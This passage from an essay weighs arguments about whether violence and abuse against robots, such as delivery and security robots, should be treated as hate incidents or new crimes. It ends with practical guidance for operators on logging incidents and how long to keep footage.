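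Oravec would look for evidence of motive first in what attackers say and post. Posting a video of an attack with a hostile message can indicate strong feeling against robots. The kind of damage may also be evidence. She suggests that smearing faeces on a robot may count as a hate incident, while putting a sticker on it may not, depending on the sticker's words or symbols. Defacing a robot to make it seem less than human could be another sign.

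These clues work badly on some of the best-known cases. The man who seriously damaged the Knightscope K5 in Hayward left no explanation, so there would be little reason to call his attack a hate crime. Marvin damaged nothing but has explained her motives to several reporters. Unless lawmakers drafted the definition carefully, it would be easier to record her act as a hate incident than to classify his.

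That would be a serious drawback, as Britain has found when police recorded insults and opinions about people. After Harry Miller, a former police officer, posted tweets about transgender issues, Humberside Police recorded them as a non-crime hate incident. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the national guidance behind such records interfered too much with freedom of expression. If the police must be this careful about recording hostility towards people, they have even less reason to record hostility towards machines.

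Oravec admits that it is often hard to tell whether hate motivated an attack, and that focusing on hateful emotions may narrow the discussion. Her evidence comes mainly from Britain and the United States. Some violence against robots may be self-defence, especially if the robot is malfunctioning or somebody has tampered with it. Another proposal she reviews would allow companies to let people take out their anger on robots, which could confuse the public about whether attacking robots is wrong.

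Her best point is that companies should find out why people attack robots. They can do this by keeping better records, without a new criminal law. A new crime would be justified only if attacks on robots do some special harm that ordinary property law misses.

### Harm to people who watch

An attack on a robot might hurt the people who see it, particularly if the robot looks or sounds like them. People sometimes treat robots as members of human groups. The psychologists Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt showed German participants a robot that they introduced as either German or Turkish, and participants preferred the German one. In a study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, participants quickly decided whether to shoot robots that might be armed, and they fired faster at darker ones. Someone of Turkish descent who watched a crowd mock a "Turkish" robot could reasonably feel mocked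 too.

The evidence is mixed. In another of Eyssel's studies, white participants credited robots that had features associated with Black people with *more* ability to plan and act, perhaps because they wanted to appear unprejudiced. All these studies measured attitudes or reactions in a laboratory, and none showed that watching robot abuse caused lasting distress.

A stronger objection is that the harm comes from contempt for a human group, so the law should deal with that contempt directly. If a man shouts racist abuse at a dark-coloured robot in front of Black pedestrians, the law on harassment or racially aggravated public disorder may already apply, and he could do the same harm by shouting at a shop mannequin. When an attack expresses no contempt for a human group, watching it is distressing in the way that watching somebody smash a bus shelter is. A crime that depended on onlookers'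 distress would also give more protection to robots that people find cute.

### The attacker's character

Immanuel Kant thought that people had no direct duties to animals. In his lectures on ethics he discussed a man who has his faithful dog shot once it is too old to work. In Kant's view the man does the dog no wrong, but he damages the kindness he ought to show other people, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward people too. Philosophers have applied the same reasoning to robots, where it has the advantage of working even if robots feel nothing.

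Kant argued that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other, but there is little evidence that cruelty to machines does the same. Strait and colleagues found that Twitter users who insulted robots were also ruder in their other tweets, but they may have been rude before they insulted robots. In a comparable study of violent video games, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) found that, among about 1,000 British teenagers, those who played violent games more were no more aggressive, according to their carers. Robots may differ from game characters because people can physically kick them. No one has yet followed robot abusers over time to see whether they become crueller to people, so the effect remains a guess.

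In *Virtue and Vice in Our Relationships with Robots* (2021), Sparrow argues that a person who takes pleasure in "torturing" a robot can show cruelty in doing so, regardless of how they treat people afterwards. He doesn't think that being nice to a robot similarly shows kindness.

His argument is persuasive when an attacker imagines that the robot is suffering and enjoys the thought. About half of the Osaka children who abused a robot believed that it could suffer, which makes their behaviour look worse. But the argument has little force against an adult who thinks of a delivery robot as a box with wheels and kicks it because it's in the way. A judge applying the argument would have to find out what the attacker imagined. Free societies also don't generally punish bad character when it harms nobody, as when a man insults a robot he owns.

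Some people go further and see nothing wrong with being mean to robots. They can argue that meanness is wrong because it hurts someone, and that being mean to a robot hurts no one. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave some of the reasoning for this view in her deliberately provocatively titled *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people owe robots nothing, and that treating machines as persons takes time and concern away from humans and lets owners escape responsibility. Armin Ronacher, who says "clanker" to remind himself that a machine isn't a friend, acts on a similar worry.

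This view is right about many insults and some harmless pranks. It doesn't excuse breaking someone else's robot or toppling one next to a toddler. It is also a poor guide to how a parent should respond to a child who believes the robot is in pain and keeps hitting it.

### Public order

In *Should Violence Against Robots Be Banned?* (2022), the legal scholar Kamil Mamak proposes banning violence against robots in public places only. Many countries already restrict public nudity, drinking or swearing, even though people may do these things at home. On his account, the wrong is committing the violence in front of others, so lawmakers could ban it without deciding whether robots have moral status.

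Mamak's ban would be easier to pass than a law on robot rights, and it would cover someone who smashed their own robot in a playground, which property law does not. But it would miss much of what companies worry about, such as the attack in Philadelphia where somebody kicked over an Uber Eats robot around midnight, when few people were there to be offended. The ban might also cover things that most people enjoy, such as robot combat tournaments, unless lawmakers wrote exceptions.

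The main difficulty is that offences against public morality are vague, so police have to decide what is offensive enough. Marvin's arrest shows how readily officers can already use a public order offence against someone who has not hurt anybody. A ban on "violence" that included blocking or pushing would give them another offence to use in this way. If a legislature adopted Mamak's idea, it should limit the offence to serious, deliberate destruction in front of people who can't easily avoid seeing it. Existing law already covers all but a few of those cases, so the new offence may not be worth creating.

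### The robot's own interests

Ryland argues that hatred could wrong robots with moral standing. Hers is the only one of these arguments in which the robot itself would be the victim. If she is right about some future machine, property law would be badly inadequate, because it would let the owner torment the machine at will.

*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) rejects robot rights altogether. Drawing on philosophical accounts of the mind that start from how people actually live, it argues that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant rights to or deny them. It also argues that AI ethics should concentrate on limiting machines, because they already harm marginalised people. It identifies the closest legal parallel as corporate rights, which have increased the power of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. It calls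 robot rights a smoke screen that could help companies avoid responsibility for what their products do.

A recent lawsuit makes that last worry more concrete. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI, a chatbot company, defended itself when a mother sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law didn't apply because the company provided a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Character.AI was relying on its users' rights rather than the chatbot's, but a company could plausibly claim rights for its chatbot too.

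Pasquale's legal and political objections are strong reasons to keep robots from owning property or suing people today. They don't show that a machine could never suffer, and his metaphysical argument will not convince anyone who accepts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle that what a mind is made of doesn't in itself affect its moral status. If a robot had the experiences of a mouse, the misdeeds of technology companies would not justify hurting it.

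One compromise would be to model the law on animal cruelty laws, which protect animals without making them legal persons and restrict owners as well as strangers. A similar law for sentient robots would forbid companies from making robots feel pain just to deter vandals. Voters can judge any bill presented as protecting robots for their own sake by whether it also restricts manufacturers. A bill that punishes a teenager for kicking a robot but lets the manufacturer treat the same robot however it likes protects the robot only as property.

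### What to record after an attack

Whichever laws apply, an operator needs reliable evidence of what happened. The log should start shortly before the first contact, because the robot may have caused the trouble by bumping into someone or stopping on a kerb ramp. It should include the time and place, the robot's speed and software version, any warning it gave, and every command from a remote operator. This kind of evidence is missing in Syoma's case. The operator should also keep the repair bill, since in Pennsylvania a few dollars more in damage can turn a summary offence into a misdemeanour.

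Staff should write down what the attacker said or wrote, word for word, and enter the motive as "unknown" if nobody stated one. A checkbox for hatred of robots would tempt staff to guess at the motive. If the attacker used racist language or seemed to choose the robot because of who owned it, staff should tell the police, because the attack could be a hate crime against people.

Filming also intrudes on the privacy of everyone who walks past, so the operator should keep less footage when events are less serious. The time limits below are suggestions, and local privacy law may require shorter ones.

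| What happened | What to keep | When to delete the footage | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A count | As soon as somebody has checked it | Nobody |
| Blocking or insults | Time, place and length of the delay | Within a few days | Nobody, unless there was a threat |
| Minor damage | Sensor log, photographs of the damage and repair bill | After 30 days, if there is no complaint or claim | The police, if the company has said it reports such damage |
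| Theft or serious damage | Original footage and logs, with a list of everyone who has opened them | When the criminal case and any claims are over | The police and the insurer |
| Injury or danger to a person | Everything, including evidence against the company | Only after taking legal advice | Emergency services first, then the police, the insurer and any safety regulator |

An injured pedestrian in Pennsylvania generally has two years to sue, and a company that expects a lawsuit must not destroy relevant evidence. It therefore can't keep the footage of a person kicking its robot but delete the footage of the robot running over that person's foot. If its system deletes footage automatically, the company has to turn off deletion for that incident.

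The company should not post the footage online. A public video could identify a child or encourage imitators, and it might give an attacker the audience they wanted. A yearly report of the number of attacks, the number of trips, and how often the company gave footage to the police would be more useful.
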